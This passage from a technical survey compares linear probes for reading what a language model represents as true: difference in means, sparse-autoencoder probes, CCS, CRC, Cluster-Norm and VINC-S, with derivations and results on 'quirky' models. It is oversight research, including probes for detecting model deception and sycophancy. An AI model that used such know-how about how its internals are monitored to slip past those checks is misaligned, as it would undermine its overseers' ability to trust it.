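The second result concerns edits that add a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model treats as true. If β is the unknown direction the model uses, adding a step of length a along u changes the model's internal score by a·(β·u). Assuming only that β is admissible, Belrose shows that the difference-in-means direction is the choice of u with the best worst case. Moving along it always changes the score in the intended way, though perhaps only slightly. For any other u, some admissible β makes the edit push the score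 the wrong way by an arbitrarily large amount.

Neither result implies that a difference-in-means probe will transfer. In the two-feature example, the gap has the direction (1, 2), and its inner product is 1 with the truth direction (1, 0) and 2 with the belief direction (0, 1). Both are positive, as the theorem requires, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either direction. The theorem also applies only to the data used to compute the class means. On statements that people get wrong, the gap is (2, −4), and its inner product with (1, 2) is −6, so the probe from the easy set is not admissible there. Belrose left the apparent robustness of difference in means under changes of data for future work.

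Mallen and colleagues suggest that causation may link a probe's direction to how well it transfers, since earlier research had argued that features which cause an outcome predict it more reliably when conditions change. They tested whether each probe's direction affects the model's answers by reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to it, so that an activation that had scored above average scored equally far below, using 300 examples per intervention. Reflection along the difference-in-means direction affected the answers much more than reflection along the logistic regression or LDA directions. However, the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where difference in means transferred best. They think errors that build up over the remaining layers may explain this, but as it stands the pattern only weakly supports the causal account.

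### A comparison of eight methods

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) is the widest comparison of simple probes. It trains a probe for every combination of eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, about 1,500 probes in total. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and tested on up to 2,000 from every dataset.

The author scored probes by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a test dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that same dataset, capped at 100%. Among probes at layer 13 or later, 36% recovered more than 80%. The highest average, 92.8%, came from a difference-in-means probe at layer 21 trained on a topic-classification dataset.

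These percentages look higher than the performance gap recovered would, because they include the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Suppose the best probe trained on a two-choice dataset is right 95% of the time. A probe that recovers 80% of that accuracy is right 76% of the time, which is 58% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. A coin flip would recover 53%. One reader raised this problem, and the author replied that the ceilings had looked sensible but were not in the write-up. The author also picked the best probe by comparing results on validation questions from datasets the probes had not been trained on. A user with no labels for the hard set couldn't do that, and would probably get less than 92.8%.

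Most of the algorithms performed similarly, though supervised methods appeared to do better than unsupervised ones. The exception was LDA, which did better than difference in means on the dataset it had trained on and worse on the others, as in the topic example above. The author suspected a bug, but the implementation called a standard software library, and one of the authors of an earlier study, which supplied some of the datasets, reported the same result. The size of the covariance matrix may be part of the reason. Each Llama-2-13b activation vector has 5,120 numbers, so the matrix has about 13 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 400 questions.

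The comparison also includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, many of them common misconceptions. By the author's test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered over 80% were measuring something beyond how likely a statement is to appear in text. Many of these probes still did worse than prompting the model. The author was not confident that TruthfulQA separates what is true from what people think is true, the distinction that matters most for hard questions.

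### Choosing a layer as regularisation

Choosing a layer also restricts the probe, because the probe cannot use features that the model has not yet computed by that layer or no longer represents there. In the quirky models, for example, the probes that followed the model's output instead of the truth came mostly from later layers.

Mallen and colleagues therefore propose the Earliest Informative Layer rule. A layer l counts as informative if

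AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC(l) is the probe's score on held-out questions of the kind it trained on, and AUROC_max is the highest such score at any layer. The rule selects the earliest informative layer. If the best layer scores 0.96, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.937. A probe at layer 12 with a score of 0.94 would then be preferable to one at layer 20 with 0.96. If no layer is informative, which can happen only when every layer scores below 0.5, the rule falls back on the middle layer.

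The calculation needs labels only for the easy set. But the idea for the rule came partly from seeing how probes at different layers transferred in the same quirky models, so those models are not an independent test of it.

Other experiments support avoiding the first layers as much as the last. In the comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat, probes at layer 9 or earlier did poorly, and the best was about halfway through the model's 40 layers. More seriously, in Poulis and colleagues' experiment on statements about cities, the rule would have chosen layer 4 or earlier, and the probe at layer 4 ranked negated statements the wrong way round. Early layers may lack the model's output, but they may also lack a representation of truth that covers anything more complicated than the training examples.

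The best layer to probe also seems to depend on the subject. *Probing and Steering* selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation, which was layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so scores on familiar data were almost no help in predicting which would transfer best.

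### Probes on sparse features

Another way to limit a probe is to give it only a few features as input. Single activations make poor features because a concept usually spreads over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hoped that each latent would represent one concept. If they do, a probe that combines a few relevant latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

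In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They ran logistic regression on the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing among them on validation data, slightly lowered performance under normal conditions. It did not meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When examples were mislabelled, ordinary logistic regression also did better on average in a direct comparison.

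For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also built test sets that differed from the training data, by translating the text, altering names or using harder examples. Ordinary logistic regression transferred better than the sparse probes overall. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. They had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. The latent ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC on French, at 0.65. Dropping latents that seemed irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, which was small compared with the loss from the change of data, and it didn't help on a third.

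Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with probes trained to detect harmful requests. They tested the probes on requests from other datasets, some disguised with tricks that did not appear in training. Dense linear probes were nearly perfect even on these requests. A probe on one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The comparison slightly favoured the dense probes, because the team had used SAEs to find and remove accidental patterns that a dense probe might have learned.

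*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is a summary of the 113-task study by two of its authors. One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do badly in the study, which used the same layer for every task. If a model doesn't represent a concept cleanly at that layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. This weakens the result as evidence about SAEs, but someone choosing a probe for hard questions would face the same difficulty.

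Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the idea of sparse features is sound but that SAEs learn the wrong features. A model may represent more concepts than it has activations, and a linear probe then can't always separate them. In one of their simulations, the label depends on one concept, but the training data omit some combinations of concepts, so a probe can succeed in training by following another concept that usually occurs with the first. They then test the probe on the omitted combinations.

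A sparse method given the true directions of the concepts had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations. An older method that learns the directions from data reached 0.92 in simulations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, but it did worse than the linear probe with more concepts. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.79% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for an SAE. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the advantage on new combinations has been shown only in simulations.

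## Rewarding probes that treat a statement and its negation consistently

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. A designer can check whether a probe's answers follow this rule without knowing which of the two is true, and so can use questions without known answers as well as questions with them.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns the rule into a training loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find a model's knowledge in its activations without labels. They reasoned that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Later work has mostly undermined that assumption, but the loss can still be added to ordinary training with labels.

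### The CCS loss

Let s+ be a question followed by "Yes" and s− the same question followed by "No". The probe gives each a probability of being true, and CCS adds up two terms:

consistency = [p(s+) − (1 − p(s−))]²

confidence = min(p(s+), p(s−))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy it without distinguishing anything, so the confidence term requires one of the probabilities to be low.

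| Probe's behaviour | p(s+) | p(s−) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent, both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Inconsistent, both false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

A probe that gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 1 is as wrong as one that gives both 0, but it has a higher loss because the confidence term only rewards probabilities near 0. As a result, a probe that gives every statement the same probability does best at 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removes this bias by using the smallest of p(s+), p(s−), 1 − p(s+) and 1 − p(s−) in the confidence term.

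The inputs in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would output 1 and 0 for every pair, achieving a loss of zero while answering "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. This removes the constant difference between the two words but keeps the difference between true and false inputs, because each group contains both.

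The loss also does not determine the probe's sign (which end of its direction means "true"), since swapping 0.95 and 0.05 in the table gives the same total. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to score both readings and kept the higher accuracy. They suggest that conjunctions could settle the sign without labels. If A and B fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them is false, so "A and B" must be false, and the side it falls on should be the false side. A few labelled easy questions would also settle the sign.

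### The principal-component version

Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) uses the same pairs without this loss. It takes the differences between the normalised "Yes" and "No" vectors and finds their top principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Questions on one side of zero along this direction get the answer "yes" and the rest get "no". The variance is large when the two scores in a pair are large and have opposite signs, so CRC rewards much the same behaviour as CCS. CRC can be solved directly, whereas CCS starts from random weights and can reach different solutions on different runs.

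Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that CRC was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. This suggests that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the model's own zero-shot answers, which it gives without seeing any worked examples. They calibrated these answers by moving the cut-off until they split evenly between the two options. They used logistic regression, trained on the same pairs with labels, as a ceiling. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets.

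| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of 4 points closes about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. Most of the gain comes from T5, and the other four models gain less than 2 points on average. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

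CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. Burns and colleagues also put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%, slightly more than before. CCS was therefore not just copying the model's output. It did worse than supervised probes on the quirky models, which are a more direct test of whether a probe can differ from the output.

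### Random probes

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how accurate probes are without any training. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. After he fixed the sign as in the original experiments, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

The choice of sign explains only a little of this. Guessing 400 answers by coin flip, then keeping either the guesses or their opposites, whichever scored higher, would give an average accuracy of about 52%. Some feature that separates right answers from wrong ones must be so prominent in these activations that even a random direction picks it up, though the direction may point the wrong way. Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% would still cut errors to a fifth, and he doubted that random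 probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He agreed that they were a better baseline than 50%.

Roger also found that CCS probes were less consistent than their accuracy suggested. On test questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than assigning every statement a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both answers, "Yes" and "No", as true or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because the final answer averages p(s+) with 1 − p(s−), so a confident correct probability can outweigh a wrong one. More data or stronger regularisation might help, since removing the small weight penalty made the test loss much worse.

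In a third experiment, Roger ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. He took this as evidence of many truth-like features, which would make it hard to find the one that matches the model's beliefs. Burns disagreed, because many planes can divide two well-separated clusters, so all 20 probes might be sorting the questions in the same way. Roger also found that removing the single difference-in-means direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, which fits Burns's explanation.

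### Any yes-or-no property can have zero loss

The main theoretical objection, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that a probe can have zero loss while detecting something other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair.

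A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. Replacing each with one minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.9, which reverses the answer. The consistency term and the symmetric version of the confidence term are each 0.01 before and after the change. Making this change for selected questions can turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss.

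The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. Training can find only features that the probe can read from the model's representations, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that the loss does not ensure that the most prominent of these will be knowledge.

### Random words and a character's opinion

To find out what CCS learns in practice, they ran it on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair consisted of a review labelled "positive" and the same review labelled "negative". They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both inputs for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. CCS, CRC and a standard clustering method had all classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. CRC and the clustering method detected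 the random word instead, as did a substantial share of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen without regard to the review. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might instead detect only whether Alice's word matches the label, without representing her belief.

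In a third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion about the question being asked. It shows her classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her answer for companies, though CRC mostly remained accurate. This result is less secure than the other two, because probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, whose proposed repair is described below, could not reproduce the effect in three other models.

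Logistic regression worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. However, it was scored on the same examples it was trained on.

### Whether these probes really have a low loss

One reader thought the banana result conflicted with the loss. Both inputs in a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same probability. Such a probe is as inconsistent as possible and should have a high loss.

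One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the random word and the label:

| Random word | Label in the input | Detects "Banana" | Detects the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 |

The combination takes opposite values on the two inputs in each pair, so a probe that reads it has zero loss, and its final answer is 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination, because it is 1 for half of the "positive" inputs and 0 for the other half. The intended probe has the same form, with the review's sentiment in place of the random word, so normalising away all such combinations would remove the right answer too.

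A linear probe can read the combination only if the model has already computed it and represented it along its own direction. The reader doubted that models do this for arbitrary pairs of features and ran experiments to disprove it, but the results supported the researcher. That makes the explanation plausible, although the paper did not include the plots the researcher cited as direct evidence.

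### Normalising within clusters

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove such distractions before training. They average the two activation vectors in each pair. Truth largely cancels out, because one input is true and the other false, while anything the inputs share, such as "Banana", remains. They then cluster pairs with similar averages and normalise the activations separately within each cluster. Among "positive" inputs that all end in "Banana", the combination is constant, so subtracting their average removes it. Sentiment still varies within the cluster, so it remains.

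On reviews with random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of CRC from 0.51 to 0.81. Both were still below logistic regression, at 0.94, even though a random word is an obvious distraction. Laurito and colleagues say that the normalisation does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. What people believe flips between a statement and its negation, just as truth does, so it also cancels in the average and the normalisation does not remove it.

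### Which of the two terms matters

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS works well. The full loss gave average accuracies of 87% to 100%. The confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, but the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%. Preventing the probe from shrinking its weights to zero, or from choosing a direction in which the training data don't vary, didn't make up for the missing confidence term.

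Their explanation is that confident probabilities require large scores, so the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term is easy to satisfy in a direction where the activations barely vary, since every probability is then near 0.5. In practice CCS therefore favours salient features, which fits the experiments with bananas and Alice.

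Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the variance in each direction. This gives a direct solution with no random start, and it matches CCS where CCS is reliable. It doesn't guarantee that the top direction tracks truth either. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the top direction separated pleasant from unpleasant answers, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

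### Burns's argument for unlabelled methods

Soon after the paper appeared, Burns made a longer-term case for CCS. He argued that for a method that uses no human labels, questions beyond human ability are not fundamentally different from ordinary ones, so success on ordinary questions is some evidence that the method will work on harder ones. He expected a superhuman model to represent only a few truth-like features, such as what is true and what a human would say. An improved version of CCS might find them all, and a little more information would then be enough to identify the one that represents what is true.

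That information doesn't have to come from labels. On a question that only the model can answer, the "what a human would say" feature should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident. Burns said the 2022 experiments had not shown that CCS could make this distinction. He thought there was about a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in a suitable way, perhaps after some adjustment to their training or prompts.

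Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They put the chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment above 95%, and the same chance for the wider family of unlabelled consistency methods at about 70%. The evidence for their view is also incomplete, because when they tried to show CCS finding the beliefs associated with a political stance, they mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes.

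Another reader questioned how much it helps to avoid labels. They argued that if truth has a simple representation, a regularised supervised probe should find it too, and that adding any available labels to an unsupervised method can only make it more likely to work. But if a method needed those labels to do well, this reader would suspect that it was overfitting.

### Adding the terms to a label loss

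With labels for the easy set, CCS becomes a regularisation term:

total loss = label loss on the easy set + strength × CCS loss on unlabelled pairs

The labels on the easy questions determine whether a high probe output means true or false. They also rule out features like the random words, since a probe that tracks "Banana" would get about half of the easy questions wrong. But they don't rule out human belief, which matches the truth on every easy question.

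In the two-feature example, truth t and human belief h both change sign when a statement is negated, so the score a·t + b·h does too. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, every choice of weights satisfies the CCS consistency term perfectly, and only the confidence term can distinguish between them. The table gives the confidence term's value on two kinds of hard question for the five probes that fit the labels equally well.

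| Weights (a, b) | People hold the wrong belief (h = −t) | People have no opinion (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| (3, 1) | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| (2, 2) | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| (1, 3) | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| (0, 4) | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

When people are mistaken, the term favours the direct translator, (4, 0), and the human simulator, (0, 4), equally. It pushes the probe towards whichever feature already has the larger weight, so it can't correct a probe that starts with more weight on the wrong one. When people have no opinion, the term favours the direct translator, as Burns suggested. Designers therefore have a reason to choose unlabelled questions on which people have no opinion rather than a mistaken one, though it may be difficult to tell the two kinds apart. This choice assumes that no other feature matching the easy labels, such as the beliefs of a simulated expert, gives confident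 answers to those questions.

Mixing the two kinds of question is less reliable. If half are of each kind and a + b stays at 4, the average loss has a second minimum near (1.2, 2.8). Gradient descent that starts on that side can stop there, producing a probe that still follows human belief where people are wrong.

The consistency term is more useful against probes that score a statement and its negation both high or both low. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes, for example, misjudged statements containing "not". Such a probe gives high scores to both "The city of Paris is in France" and its negation. If both probabilities are 0.9, the consistency term is 0.64. Pairs that differ in the word "not" would reveal this fault, but pairs that differ only in a final "Yes" or "No" might not. The term can't create a better direction in a layer that has none, but comparing its value across layers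 would give a designer a reason to avoid layers like that.

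## One objective for labels, negation and paraphrase: the VINC-S experiment

CCS varied so much between runs, datasets and models that finding a good probe could take many attempts. In spring 2023, a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere worked on a more robust successor. Their method, VINC-S, combines labels and negation consistency with a requirement that a probe give rewordings of a statement the same score. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. VINC-S has an exact solution and needs no random start, but on the quirky models its best versions barely outperformed a difference-in-means probe.

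### Negation consistency within CRC

VINC-S builds on CRC, which picks the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Nothing obvious links this direction to truth, but the team showed that CRC contains a form of negation consistency. Let A be a probe's score for a statement and B its score for the negation. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is negative if one score tends to be high when the other is low. If each score has a variance of 1 and the scores are always exact opposites, the covariance is −1 and the total is 4. With the same variances, the total is 2 if the scores are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. CRC therefore favours probes whose scores vary a lot between statements and have opposite signs within a pair.

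This requirement is looser than the one in CCS because it applies to raw scores across a whole dataset rather than to the two probabilities in each pair. VINC-S weights the variance and the covariance separately, so an experimenter can keep one and drop the other.

### Paraphrase invariance as a loss

Rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so it shouldn't change a truth probe's score much. The VINC-S team compares this requirement to a standard computer vision technique, which trains a classifier to give the same answer when an image's appearance changes but its subject does not.

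To turn the idea into a loss, an experimenter writes k versions of each statement and k versions of its negation. Each set of k versions is a cluster. The loss is the variance of the probe's scores within a cluster, averaged over the clusters. Here are two probes' scores for three versions of one statement:

| Probe | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
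| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The averages are the same, but the loss favours probe A. Computing it does not require knowing whether the statement is true.

This loss can't work alone, because a probe that gives every statement the same score has no variance. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this failure in a model that answers questions about medical images. After training with only a consistency loss, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding an ordinary label loss prevented this. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) used a loss that needs no labels to make a model's predictions more similar across differently worded prompts. Both papers train the language model itself, whereas VINC-S trains only a probe.

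Requiring paraphrase invariance can penalize a probe that tracks features of the wording, but it does little to penalize one that tracks human belief, because people who believe a statement usually believe a paraphrase of it too.

### The four matrices

VINC-S expresses each of its four terms as a matrix. This works because variances have a simple form for a linear probe. If a set of activation vectors has covariance matrix C, the variance of the scores w·x is

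wᵀCw = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖCⱼₖ

An expression like this is called a quadratic form. For statement i, let Xᵢ⁺ be the activation vectors of its k versions and x̄ᵢ⁺ their average. Let Xᵢ⁻ and x̄ᵢ⁻ be the same for its negation. As before, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activation vectors of true and false examples.

| Term | Matrix | Value of wᵀAw |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | A_var = Cov(x̄⁺) + Cov(x̄⁻) | Variance of the scores across statements, plus the same for negations |
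| Paraphrase invariance | A_inv = −[average of Cov(Xᵢ⁺) + average of Cov(Xᵢ⁻)] | Minus the variance of the scores within clusters |
| Negative covariance | A_cov = −Cov(x̄⁺, x̄⁻) − Cov(x̄⁻, x̄⁺) | Minus twice the covariance between a statement's score and its negation's |
| Supervision | A_sup = covariance matrix of the two points μ₁ and μ₀ | A quarter of the squared gap between the classes' average scores |

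The method then chooses the weights w that maximise

wᵀ(αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cov + σA_sup)w, subject to ‖w‖ = 1

The experimenter chooses the non-negative numbers α, β, γ and σ, where σ is not the sigmoid function. Without the condition on the length of w, a probe could usually raise its total indefinitely by scaling up its weights.

### Why the best probe is an eigenvector

Call the combined matrix A. An eigenvector of A is a vector whose direction stays the same, or exactly reverses, when A multiplies it. The factor by which its length changes is its eigenvalue, which is negative if the direction reverses. The best probe is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the proof is the usual one for principal components:

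1. To maximise wᵀAw while keeping wᵀw equal to 1, form the Lagrangian wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1).
2. Its slope with respect to w is 2Aw − 2λw, because A is symmetric. Setting this to zero gives Aw = λw, so every candidate is an eigenvector.
3. For such a candidate, wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore gives the largest total.

Unlike a covariance matrix, A can have negative eigenvalues, because some of its terms subtract variance. The solution is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, even if a negative eigenvalue has a larger absolute value.

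The objective doesn't determine the sign of the direction w, since w and −w give the same total. Even the supervision term is the same for both, because it squares the gap between the classes. The team therefore used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true", choosing the sign with the higher AUROC.

For a model with 4,096 activations, A has about 16.8 million entries, however many statements go into it. Standard software can find its leading eigenvector without calculating the others. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library whose default method is VINC, the version without labels, and reports that VINC takes less time to train than CCS.

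### Labels alone give the difference in means

Write δ for the gap between the class means, μ₁ − μ₀. The two means lie half of δ on either side of their midpoint, so their covariance matrix is

A_sup = ¼δδᵀ

and the supervision term is

wᵀA_sup w = ¼(w·δ)²

For a vector w of length 1, this is largest when w points along δ. VINC-S is therefore a difference-in-means probe when α, β and γ are zero. It is essentially CRC when variance and negative covariance have equal weights and the other terms have zero weight. These two special cases are the baselines in the experiment.

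### A worked example

Suppose each prompt quotes a professor's opinion of the statement, and the activations have two independent axes. One axis represents whether the statement is true, and the other whether it agrees with the professor. Both flip under negation, since a professor who accepts a statement rejects its negation. The truth axis has a variance of 1 among statements and the same among negations. The professor axis is more salient, with a variance of 1.5 in each group.

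| Term | Truth axis | Professor axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| Negative covariance | −2 × (−1) = 2 | −2 × (−1.5) = 3 |
| Total with α = γ = 1 | 4 | 6 |

Without labels, the probe predicts the professor's opinion. The paraphrase-invariance term can't change this, because neither feature depends on the wording, so the term is zero for both. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion instead of a review's sentiment.

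Now add labels from a set in which the professor is right half the time. True statements average 1 on the truth axis and false ones average −1, while both classes average 0 on the professor axis. The gap on the truth axis is 2, so supervision adds σ × 2²/4, or σ, to truth and nothing to the professor. For a probe at an angle θ to the truth axis, the total is

(4 + σ)cos²θ + 6sin²θ

This is largest when the probe reads only the professor's opinion if σ is below 2, and when it reads only truth if σ is above 2. A small change in σ near 2 can therefore switch the probe entirely from one to the other.

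The labels can't do this if the professor was right about every labelled statement. On those statements, the value on the professor axis is always √1.5 (about 1.22) times the value on the truth axis. The class means are (1, 1.22) and (−1, −1.22), and supervision adds σ to the truth axis and 1.5σ to the professor axis. It also links the two axes, which moves the best direction between them. As σ grows, that direction approaches (1, 1.22), but no value of σ makes it (1, 0).

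As in the earlier example where belief was more salient than truth, even the limiting probe has an AUROC of 0 on statements where the professor is wrong. With smaller σ, the probe depends on the professor even more.

### The experiment on quirky models

The team tested VINC-S on the quirky models by training probes on Alice's easy questions and evaluating them on Bob's hard ones. They measured the AUROC for the correct answers to Bob's questions, averaged over all the datasets.

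Before fitting a probe, the researchers used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a chosen property. They used it to remove information about which member of the contrast pair an activation came from and which template had produced the wording. According to an earlier EleutherAI post, neutralising the direction between the two class means is necessary and sufficient to remove this information for a property with two values. This serves the same purpose as subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" vectors in CCS.

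They also combined several scores for each test question, subtracting the negation's score from the statement's and averaging the result over all the rewordings. This ensembling had a large effect on performance, and the subtraction was often necessary for good results.

The team then varied the weights on paraphrase invariance, negative covariance and supervision, with and without the variance term. They ran every combination on two sets of prompts. One set used varied templates, and the other put the varied text inside a standard frame. They reported results at the earliest informative layer (the first with nearly the best score on familiar questions) and as an average over all layers.

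### Small differences between the terms

The table shows results with standardised templates, averaged over all layers.

| Method | Terms used | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | Variance, without negative covariance | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | Supervision only | 0.63 |
| CRC | Variance and negative covariance equally | 0.611 |

The best settings beat difference in means by 0.018. All three scores are low partly because the average includes layers that nobody would choose to probe. At the earliest informative layer, every combination with the variance term did well, so that layer offered little basis for choosing among them.

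The variance term helped most consistently. This surprised the team, who had suspected that it wasn't useful because it had no principled justification. Negative covariance lowered the average over layers, although the variance term offset some of the harm. CRC had seemed better motivated once the team showed that it contained a negation-consistency term, but that term was the harmful part. Schouten and Bloem later found a similar pattern in CCS, where the consistency term alone did much worse than the confidence term alone.

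Labels were somewhat useful, but among probes that combined paraphrase invariance with one other term, labels did no better than variance and perhaps marginally worse. Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The score of 0.648 applies to all settings that included variance and left out negative covariance, so adding labels or paraphrase invariance to the variance term seems to have made little difference.

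Variance may not be as useful in other models. It picks out truth only if truth is the most salient feature, and fine-tuning each quirky model on a single task probably made the correct answer unusually salient.

The team called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". They found no evidence that any method would generalise predictably better than the others, and they published the results for transparency.

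### Why consistency terms may have little to add

Ensembling may have removed some of the variation that the consistency terms were meant to remove. Suppose a probe's score for a statement is t + c, where t depends on truth and c on the topic. Its score for the negation is −t + c, because the topic stays the same. Negative covariance would penalise c during training, but subtracting the negation's score from the statement's gives 2t, which removes c anyway. Averaging over rewordings likewise removes much of the variation that paraphrase invariance penalises, and LEACE had already removed the constant effect of each template. The baselines also used ensembling and LEACE, so the experiment measured only what the extra terms added beyond these.

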